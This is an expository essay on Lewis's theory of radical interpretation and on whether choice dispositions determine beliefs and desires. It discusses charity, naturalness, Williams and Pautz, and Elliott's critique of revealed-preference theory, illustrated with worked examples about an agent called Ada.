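Lewis treated charity as part of what makes an interpretation best, not as a guess about how people's minds happen to work. He also held that for a state to have a certain content just is for the best interpretation to assign it that content. So charity partly determines what Ada desires, rather than helping us discover a desire that her choices have already settled. If Lewis is right, her choices and evidence can't constitute her desires on their own.

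Lewis didn't show that charity would remove all the troublesome indeterminacy. Elliott observes that Lewis gave little argument that it would narrow the interpretations enough, and said little about what makes a content eligible.

### Whether contents have to be natural

Lewis said that eligibility depends partly on the naturalness of properties. Natural properties make the things that share them objectively similar, and they appear in the laws of nature. Having a certain electric charge is a perfectly natural property. Addition isn't perfectly natural, but Lewis considered quaddition even less natural because its rule changes for large numbers.

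Many philosophers read Lewis as saying that, other things being equal, our thoughts and words are about the most natural candidate. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker (2004) reads him as a "global descriptivist", for whom the correct interpretation of someone's total theory is the admissible one that comes closest to making it true. Schwarz objects that this contradicts most of what Lewis wrote about language and thought. He thinks Lewis defended the view only for the sake of argument, in reply to Hilary Putnam.

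Weatherson argues in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that naturalness matters to Lewis's theory only because it matters to rationality. After seeing many green emeralds, Ada has enough evidence to believe that all emeralds are green but not that they are all grue, so it would be uncharitable to attribute the second belief to her.

Weatherson distinguishes two kinds of naturalness. A property is natural in the metaphysical sense if sharing it makes things really similar and it appears in the laws of nature. It is natural in the epistemic sense if we can reasonably generalise from observed cases to unobserved ones without first having evidence that such generalisations work. Colours are natural in the epistemic sense but not very natural in the metaphysical sense. The property of being in a world where all emeralds are green isn't metaphysically natural either, since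 everything in such a world has it, however different those things are. Weatherson concludes that epistemic naturalness is the kind an interpreter needs.

In *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, Schwarz argues that Lewis could have dropped the general principle about naturalness without much harm. A saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup, so naturalness doesn't explain why we shouldn't say that Mary has a basic desire for mud. For that, we need a principle that people don't generally want such things. A desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo is even more unusual, so the same kind of principle can exclude it too. Schwarz suggests that everyday psychology contains many specific principles of this sort. We can state each one without mentioning what we ourselves want, which matters for a theory meant to explain what wanting is.

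The hospital example supports Schwarz's point about desires. A small number of patients is no less natural than a large number, so a preference for natural contents doesn't exclude the reversed account. We might exclude it because it makes Ada distrust a letter she has no reason to doubt, which is close to Weatherson's explanation. But if no letter arrives, she can reasonably think the hospital will treat few patients. We then need a principle about desire to exclude the reversed account, such as that people who give money to hospitals usually want them to treat the sick.

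It is also unclear how much indeterminacy these principles have to remove. The essay *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints* points out that Lewis interpreted a state by what it does in all the actual and possible people who have it. The difference between taking grass to be green and taking it to be grue should show up in some of them. Some indeterminacy might remain, for example between addition and quaddition, but it would be much less radical. This reply works only if the difference affects what some of those people do in response to their evidence. Lewis's groups already take account of what Ada would do with any evidence, so an interpretation that differs only about things no such person could detect would still fit.

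### Reasons from perception and experience

Williams developed a different account of the extra constraints in his 2020 book *The Metaphysics of Representation*. Adam Pautz, in *Book Symposium*, illustrates it with Sally, an ancestor of ours who lived before language and who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. Williams first explains the contents of her perception and her decision by the biological functions of her inner states. One state has the function of responding to round, red things, and another of making her hand move in a certain direction.

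The next stage assigns contents to the inner states between perception and action. Williams thinks that in humans these states are sentences in a language of thought, which people don't experience. The correct interpretation is the one that makes Sally most rational overall, where rationality includes being consistent, taking suitable means to her ends and responding well to her reasons. An interpretation on which she believes there is a tomato in front of her and wants to eat it does better than one on which she believes there is a chunk of mud there and wants to eat that. Both would explain her action, but her perception gives her a reason to believe that there is something round and red in front of her.

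Pautz accepts much of this but thinks that Williams neglects conscious experience. He argues that the way the tomato looks to Sally gives her a reason to believe that something round and red is there, whatever the biological function of her inner state. Experience can also give her reasons to want things. If she is in terrible pain, she has a reason to want it to stop, so the best interpretation will tend to give her that desire. This explains why the link between pain and wanting it to stop doesn't seem like a coincidence.

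Pautz also objects to making beliefs and desires depend on a hidden inner language. Suppose that for ten seconds the inner words for red and green switched places throughout someone's mind, but her experiences and all her dispositions stayed the same. Williams's theory seems to imply that her beliefs about colours changed completely without her noticing, but Pautz thinks they clearly didn't.

He therefore proposes that people can believe something in two ways. The best interpretation of their experiences and behaviour may assign them the belief directly. They may also be disposed to accept, aloud or in inner speech, a sentence of their public language with that meaning. Sally could believe in the first way that there is a tomato in front of her, but she would need a language to believe that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth.

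Neither theory clearly settles every case. Pautz asks which principle of rationality would make Sally's inner word "plus" mean addition rather than a function that differs only for numbers too large for her to compute. He raises the same question about "game", which could stand for either of two properties that differ only in one extremely remote possibility. If Williams has to appeal to naturalness here, it is unclear how he could derive it from rationality. Pautz admits that the question also arises when he applies the theory to public language.

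A theory that assigns desires by what is reasonable can't settle which of two equally reasonable accounts is correct. Suppose Ada has a faint hope about whether a star nobody will ever see has an odd or an even number of planets, and this hope never affects anything she says or does. She may think an even number slightly more likely and hope for it, or think an odd number slightly more likely and hope for that. Her choices and evidence fit both accounts, and neither is more charitable or more natural. In Lewis's simplified model, it is therefore indeterminate what she hopes for. Pautz also allows an interpreter to use inner speech and mental images, so his theory may settle what Ada hopes for if she has ever silently told herself that she hopes the number is even.

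## Which hypothetical choices could reveal preferences

Savage's theorem and Lewis's argument seem to contradict each other. If Ada's preferences are just what she would choose, the theorem's uniqueness clause seems to imply that her choices determine what she wants. Lewis argued that they don't, since we can redistribute credence and value among worlds without changing her choices. Elliott has no doubt that Lewis knew the theorems when he wrote this in 1983, and asks why he never mentioned them.

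### Why unrealistic acts don't fully explain the conflict

Even if nobody meets the theorems' consistency conditions, Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to whether the theorems threaten Lewis. Lewis's argument doesn't rely on intransitive preferences or violations of the sure-thing principle, so it applies to perfectly consistent people too.

Elliott reports Schwarz's later suggestion that Lewis distrusted the theorems because they assume an implausibly rich set of options. This is a more promising explanation. If no agent could choose among all of Savage's act functions, his theorem wouldn't show that anyone's choices determine her desires.

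Elliott doesn't think this is the fundamental issue. If Ada cared only about whether she got wet, she could perform every act function, but Lewis's argument would still apply to her, because it doesn't depend on how many things she cares about. We therefore need an explanation that works even when the agent can perform every act the theorem requires.

### Changing the options or changing the evidence

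Elliott's explanation, in a draft of 2021, is that Lewis and the users of the theorems rely on different kinds of hypothetical choice.

An option-counterfactual choice is what an agent would choose if her options were different. For example, Ada would take the bus if the bus and a taxi were her only options. An evidence-counterfactual choice is what an agent would choose if her sensory evidence had been different. For example, Ada would take a taxi if she had seen floodwater in the street.

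The revealed-preference principle is about option-counterfactual choices, whereas Lewis used only evidence-counterfactual ones. In a 1980 passage that Elliott quotes, Lewis wrote that certain credences and values are yours because you are disposed to act in the ways they rationalise, and would have been so disposed if your "life history of experience" had been different. His interpreter therefore knows what Ada has sensed and done, and what she would have done if she had sensed something else.

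Elliott gives three obvious reasons why these facts may not settle Ada's preferences. What she takes her options to be depends on her beliefs. She may be indifferent between what she does and something else. And if her options differ on Monday and Tuesday, her choices don't show how Monday's options compare with Tuesday's. He then sets these problems aside and argues that we still couldn't work out her preferences even if we knew her options, she were never indifferent, and the same options were always open to her.

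### Four ways to get to work

Elliott's example has four options. Suppose Ada can walk to work, cycle, take the bus or take a taxi, and ranks them in that order. She walks, which shows that walking is her favourite. To find out how she ranks the rest, we need to know what she would do after learning exactly the following:

| What Ada learns, and nothing more | What she then does | What this shows |
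|---|---|---|
| She will cycle, take the bus or take a taxi. | cycles | She prefers cycling to the bus and to a taxi. |
| She will take the bus or a taxi. | takes the bus | She prefers the bus to a taxi. |

This evidence removes her favourite options without affecting the others. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of cycling depends only on her credences given that she cycles. If she cycles, it is already true that she cycles, takes the bus or takes a taxi, so learning this doesn't change those credences. For any world w,

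Cr(w | she cycles, and she cycles or takes the bus or a taxi) = Cr(w | she cycles).

However, no experience has exactly the content "Ada will cycle, take the bus or take a taxi". In Lewis's theory, a piece of evidence describes everything Ada senses over some period, and no such description is equivalent to that sentence.

Suppose she sees a sign saying that floods have closed the footpath. The sign rules out walking, but it is also evidence that the roads are flooded. Let cycling have utility 8 for her on dry roads and 0 on flooded ones, and let the bus have utility 5 in either case. If her credence that the roads are flooded was 0.1 before she saw the sign, cycling had an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If the sign raises her credence to 0.9, its expected utility falls to 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. She takes the bus, although she preferred cycling before she saw the sign. Her choice shows her ranking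 of the two after seeing the sign, not her earlier one.

A sign that said only "footpath closed" might not change her ranking. But the interpreter would have to know what she inferred from the sign to know that it didn't, and what she inferred depends on her other beliefs.

Giving Ada more options and more kinds of evidence wouldn't help either. If she could make any proposition true, and any proposition could be her evidence, she would always bring about the best world her evidence allowed. Varying the evidence would show us how she ranks individual worlds, but not how she ranks propositions that are true in several worlds.

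For example, suppose there are only three worlds: a good day, an ordinary day and a bad day. We could learn that an agent ranks them in that order. But whether she prefers "good or bad" to "ordinary" also depends on how likely she thinks a good day is compared with a bad one. One of these two propositions must be true, so she would learn nothing from being told that one of them is true, and she would choose a good day. If she learned anything more, she would rule out at least one of the three days, and we would no longer be testing the same pair.

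Elliott reconciles Savage's theorem with Lewis's argument by distinguishing rankings of acts from behaviour. Savage's theorem is about which credences and utilities could produce a given ranking of act functions. In Lewis's theory, credences and values determine what Ada would do after each possible stream of evidence. Two pairs of credence and utility functions can produce different rankings but the same behaviour after every stream of evidence, so uniqueness in Savage's theory doesn't imply uniqueness in Lewis's.

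Elliott concludes that there is more underdetermination than Lewis claimed, because evidence-counterfactual choices may not settle even the total credence and average value of each of Lewis's groups of worlds.

### A hundred options reduced to two

We could also give the interpreter the facts about option-counterfactual choices. If one kind of hypothetical choice is admissible, it isn't obvious why the other shouldn't be. Elliott replies that option-counterfactual choices don't in general reveal an agent's actual preferences, and that the revealed-preference principle is therefore false.

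People usually have far more options than a decision table includes. Someone deciding between a Thai and an Italian restaurant could also dance or sing. Suppose Ada has 100 options and would choose the one she ranks first. The revealed-preference principle implies that if her only options were the ones she ranks 83rd and 84th, she would choose the 83rd. Elliott asks whether her beliefs would be the same in that situation.

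If an agent's beliefs stayed the same when her favourite option became unavailable, she would still believe that she could take it, so nothing would explain why she behaved differently. If someone had secretly locked her front door overnight, for example, she would still try to leave through it. To choose the 83rd option instead, she would need what Elliott calls magical access to her options, which would change her behaviour without changing her beliefs.

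If the agent's beliefs changed in the hypothetical situation, her choice would reflect the new beliefs. She would have discovered that almost everything she thought she could do was impossible, and she would probably draw other conclusions from this. Suppose the 83rd option is standing in the garden, which has utility 2 if it is safe outside and −100 if it is dangerous. The 84th is sitting in the cellar, which has utility 1 either way.

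| | Credence that it is dangerous outside | Expected utility of the garden | Expected utility of the cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada has all 100 options | 0.001 | 1.898 | 1 |
| Ada learns that she has only these two | 0.1 | −8.2 | 1 |

She actually prefers the garden, but she would choose the cellar if she had only these two options.

Elliott assumes that the agent's basic values stay the same. Even so, we can be certain only if her new credences match her old ones conditional on taking the 83rd or 84th option that she would choose the 83rd. But she learns that the other 98 options are impossible, which is much stronger than learning that she will take one of these two. For example, someone can be sure that she will either walk or cycle to work while knowing that the buses are running. Ruling those options out would require "a major rethink of the causal structure of the world".

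Elliott acknowledges that Hausman had already given a similar argument in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). Unlike the argument from belief, this argument applies even if we know exactly what Ada takes her options to be. Elliott says that responses to Hausman's book seem to have neglected it and concentrated on the argument from belief. Beck (2024) also doesn't include it among the two most common arguments against revealed preference theory. The replies considered next are therefore ones a defender could make, not ones taken from a published answer to Elliott.

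### Small restrictions and laboratory menus

Elliott accepts that the revealed-preference principle is plausible when we take away only a few options. In an example from Guala, Tony prefers the restaurant Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed, so he goes to Pizza Bella Napoli. If he could also have gone to a third restaurant, his choice is good evidence that he ranks Bella Napoli above it. Learning that one restaurant is closed doesn't usually change what people think of the others, although it might if Tony thought health inspectors had closed Vesuvio over a bad batch of local cheese.

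But small restrictions reveal only how someone ranks the options near the top. To get Ada to choose between her 83rd and 84th options, we have to remove the 82 that she ranks higher. Removing all of them would affect her beliefs, even if removing any one would hardly do so.

Elliott's argument doesn't seem to undermine laboratory choice experiments either, though for a different reason. An experimenter who offers Ada a choice of two tickets adds two options without removing her others, such as leaving the room or singing. If she ranks both tickets above everything else she could do, she will take the one she ranks highest. We can then infer that she prefers it to the other ticket without using the revealed-preference principle.

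But experiments like this can't reveal all the preferences that Savage's theorem requires, because nobody can offer an impossible act. An experimenter could pay Ada £500 to choose between the garden and the cellar, but this would show how she ranks them when each comes with £500, and she may rank them differently without the money. The offer can also change her beliefs. If someone offers her generous odds on dry weather, she may suspect that they have seen a forecast of rain.

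### Holding other beliefs fixed

A defender could instead stipulate that when Ada's options change, only her credences about what would happen if she went into the garden or the cellar stay fixed. Her other beliefs can't all stay fixed too, because she believes that her legs work and that the front door is unlocked, which implies that she can go out. Under this stipulation, the garden would keep its expected utility of 1.898, and she would choose it, as the principle predicts.

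This may make the principle true of people who maximise expected utility and whose basic values don't change, but it also makes the principle much less useful to an interpreter. Any realistic way of limiting Ada to two options would change those credences. We have to specify the hypothetical situation partly by what she would believe there, so we can't use her choice in it to explain her beliefs and desires in non-mental terms.

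Defenders of revealed preference theory face the same problem when they answer the argument from belief. Beck considers the reply that an agent's beliefs are part of the circumstances in which she chooses. Guala calls this move "eminently sensible and scientifically correct", but says it defeats the behaviourist's purpose unless we can define beliefs in terms of behaviour too. Hausman made a similar point in a passage from 2000, which Berneman quotes in *A Critique of Hausman’s Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*. He accepted that choices can reveal preferences if we take beliefs as given, but denied that this supports "the claim that choice defines preference".

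Berneman thinks even this concedes too much. An investor may want the highest return and believe that a soybean fund offers it, but buy a US mutual fund by mistake or on an emotional impulse. So the defender also has to stipulate that Ada's beliefs and preferences produce her choice in the normal way.

Thoma's rule for describing options doesn't solve the problem. If Ada avoids the garden because she learns that almost everything else is impossible, the rule requires us to describe the option as "standing in the garden when almost nothing else is possible". That description fits her hypothetical choice but not the option she has today.

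The defender might try to replace the beliefs with the inputs that produce them. Clarke argues that functionalist hypotheses about the mind collapse into hypotheses about dispositions that link inputs to outputs, unless we place unwelcome restrictions on what counts as a cognitive variable. If so, perhaps we can describe Ada's dispositions without mentioning beliefs. But if the inputs are her sensory evidence, the choices are again evidence-counterfactual, and no sensory evidence would remove her favourite options and leave everything else unchanged.

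### Preference or indifference

Elliott's argument against the principle assumes that Ada is never indifferent. If she takes tea when she could have had coffee, she may prefer tea or may not care which she has. Some theorists allow for this by assigning each menu the set of all options the agent would be willing to choose from it. If Ada is indifferent, the set contains both drinks. But she takes only one drink at a time, so a single choice doesn't show whether the set has one member or two. Watching her longer may not settle it, since she might take tea every day out of habit, or alternate because her tastes keep changing.

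Savage's remedy, a small bonus added to one option, can't establish exact indifference. If Ada takes whichever drink comes with a penny, she may still prefer one drink by less than a penny's worth, though smaller bonuses can detect weaker preferences. The bonus can also mislead us about people who can't compare two options. Someone torn between the army and the priesthood may still choose the priesthood after we add a penny to the army, and we would wrongly record a definite preference.

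We can measure an agent's credences even if we can't detect indifference. If Ada chooses X over Y, we can infer that she doesn't rank Y above X. Suppose her credence in rain is exactly 0.75, so she is indifferent between betting on rain and betting on six of the eight possible sequences of three coin tosses. If she bets on rain, we infer that her credence is at least 0.75, and if she bets on the sequences, we infer that it is at most 0.75. Both inferences are correct, and whichever bet she chooses, bets on longer sequences will narrow the range to 0.75. We can measure her utilities in the same way.

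This works only if she definitely prefers one prize to the other. It fails for the monk who is indifferent to everything, and offering him a penny won't show that he is indifferent, because he doesn't care about pennies either. So before we can learn from Ada's bets what she believes, we need to know at least one thing she wants. An observer can usually guess this safely, but a theorist who wants to define her desires by her choices can't start from a guess about her desires.

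### Relations within a mind

Elliott concludes that theorems like Ramsey's and Savage's don't show how choice dispositions could determine beliefs and desires on any plausible theory. He still thinks the theorems are useful for relating mental states to one another. If Ada's preferences are themselves mental states, a theorem can show which credences and utilities would produce them. This could help philosophers reduce some mental states to others, for example by explaining degrees of belief in terms of preferences. Functionalists could also use the theorems to describe how beliefs, basic values and preferences are connected. Neither project has to derive preferences from choices, so the argument from reduced options doesn't affect them.

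He also says it would be "quite amazing" if no representation theorem of any form were relevant to radical interpretation. A theorem suited to Lewis's project would have to start from what Ada would do after each possible stream of evidence. But those facts may not even settle whether she prefers the bus to a taxi, as her journey to work illustrates.
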